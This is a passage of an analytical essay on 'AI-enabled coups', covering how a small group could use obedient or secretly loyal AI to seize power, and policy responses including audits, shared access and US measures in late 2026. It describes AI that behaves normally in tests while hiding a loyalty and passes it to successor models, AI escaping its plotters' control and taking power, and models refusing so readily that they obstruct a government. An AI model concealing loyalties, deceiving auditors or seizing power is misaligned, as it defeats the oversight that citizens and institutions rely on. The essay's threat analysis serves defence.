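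Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a company or a small group inside a state could exploit the lead. The most obvious is that a head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys him personally. In his interview with Gultasli, Davidson says that people already expect machines to do as they are told, so leaders may want "complete obedience" from AI. Among thousands of soldiers, some would probably refuse an order, but copies of a model trained to obey would probably all carry it out.

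The AI's loyalty could also be secret. The head of a laboratory, or someone else with enough control over training, might build a model that behaves normally in every test but serves him when the opportunity comes. If that model helped design its successors, it could give them the same loyalty. An army might buy these systems without knowing whom they served. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units chose not to intervene.

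Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to the best AI. They could use it to plan strategy, hack opponents, design weapons or influence public opinion. They might build up power for months before doing anything that looked like a coup. A company executive with exclusive access and a president with an army could also help each other.

A successful coup could lead to wider domination. Davidson argues that exporting companies and reluctant citizens make it hard for the United States to outgrow the rest of the world, but a group that had seized the government could overrule them. If obedient AI also ran much of the economy, the group could block almost any sale that would help other countries catch up.

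### Does gradual arrival protect democracies?

Exclusive access is less of an advantage when several companies have similar AI. A group that used one laboratory's best model to attack a country's institutions would face courts, journalists and security services whose models were only slightly worse. But the group would need an advantage only over its opponents at home, who might have nothing better than the models sold to the public. If the best systems are restricted for security reasons, the gap between a government's AI and its critics' AI could be much larger than the gap between two laboratories.

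If robots take years to build, soldiers and workers will also be around for a long time. A dictator who still needs workers to run hospitals, ports and power stations has to worry about strikes. This is one of the better reasons to expect a gradual takeoff to be safer, but it holds only while the economy depends on human labour. People who wait until they are sure a coup is under way may already have lost much of their ability to resist.

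Replacing officials slowly may also provoke less resistance than replacing them suddenly. Each step could save money and make some office more efficient, so opponents would have trouble saying which step was dangerous. Davidson sees an early version of this efficiency argument in DOGE, Elon Musk's project to cut waste in the American government. Even if nobody planned a coup, a president could inherit a civil service with too few people left to refuse him.

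A separate objection is that the plotters might lose control of their own AI. A reader of *AI-enabled coups* argued that the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. An AI with its own aims could then take power itself. This risk might deter a cautious group, but a group that had worked successfully with its AI for years might not take it seriously.

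### Rules, audits and shared access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want laboratories to set and enforce rules against using AI to seize power. Under these rules, AI systems would refuse to help with a coup or to build secret loyalties into other systems, and those used in government would obey the law rather than one person. They also want laboratories to check their systems for hidden loyalties and to protect the training process from their own senior staff as well as from outsiders.

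Such rules could work well against a minister who only uses a model, but less well against the people who train it, because they can train another one. Someone also has to decide which orders are illegal. A model that refuses too readily could obstruct an elected government in an emergency, and whoever wrote its rules would have gained political power without being elected. Hidden loyalties are also difficult to find, because a model designed to conceal one may pass the tests. Auditors would have a better chance if they could inspect the training data and records of who changed what.

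The paper also recommends giving several institutions access to the best systems, so that a legislature or a court could use AI as capable as the president's. Armies should buy AI from more than one supplier, so that no single company could turn all their systems against the state. But wider access gives spies and criminals more opportunities. Sharing access with a few institutions that already check one another would provide most of the benefit with much less of this risk.

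By comparison, American policy in late 2026 requires little of AI companies. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also issued an executive order, and his vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A few days later Trump announced a government body to deal with super intelligence (CBS News, 2026, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

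The companies met with officials on 3 December and agreed on deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists. Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. An independent committee of its board should also meet by that date to review whether the company is complying.

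An outside auditor could help against a plot inside a company, if the company let the auditor see enough. But the controls CNA describes are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. In a coup, the models might be doing exactly what the chief executive or the president wanted. Nothing in the published terms requires anyone to look for secret loyalties or limits how the government itself may use AI.

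State law fills some of the gap. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, which is valuable while people still do much of the research, since one engineer could expose a plot. As passed, the law does not require independent audits, and a state has little power over what the federal government does with AI.

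Davidson's first choice in the interview is more transparency about how companies train and test their systems, partly because he worries that heavy regulation could hold back AI as he thinks it held back nuclear power. More radically, he suggests that America's allies could demand a switch that disables American data centres if the United States ever cut off their access to AI. The switch might also restrain a faction that had captured the American government. But the United States would be very reluctant to give foreign governments one, and a faction in control of the data centres would try to remove it.

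The best time to agree on the proposals in *AI-enabled coups* is before anyone is clearly ahead, as with arms treaties. If a president, a general and a chief executive don't know which of them will control the best AI, each has a reason to support rules that protect them from the other two.
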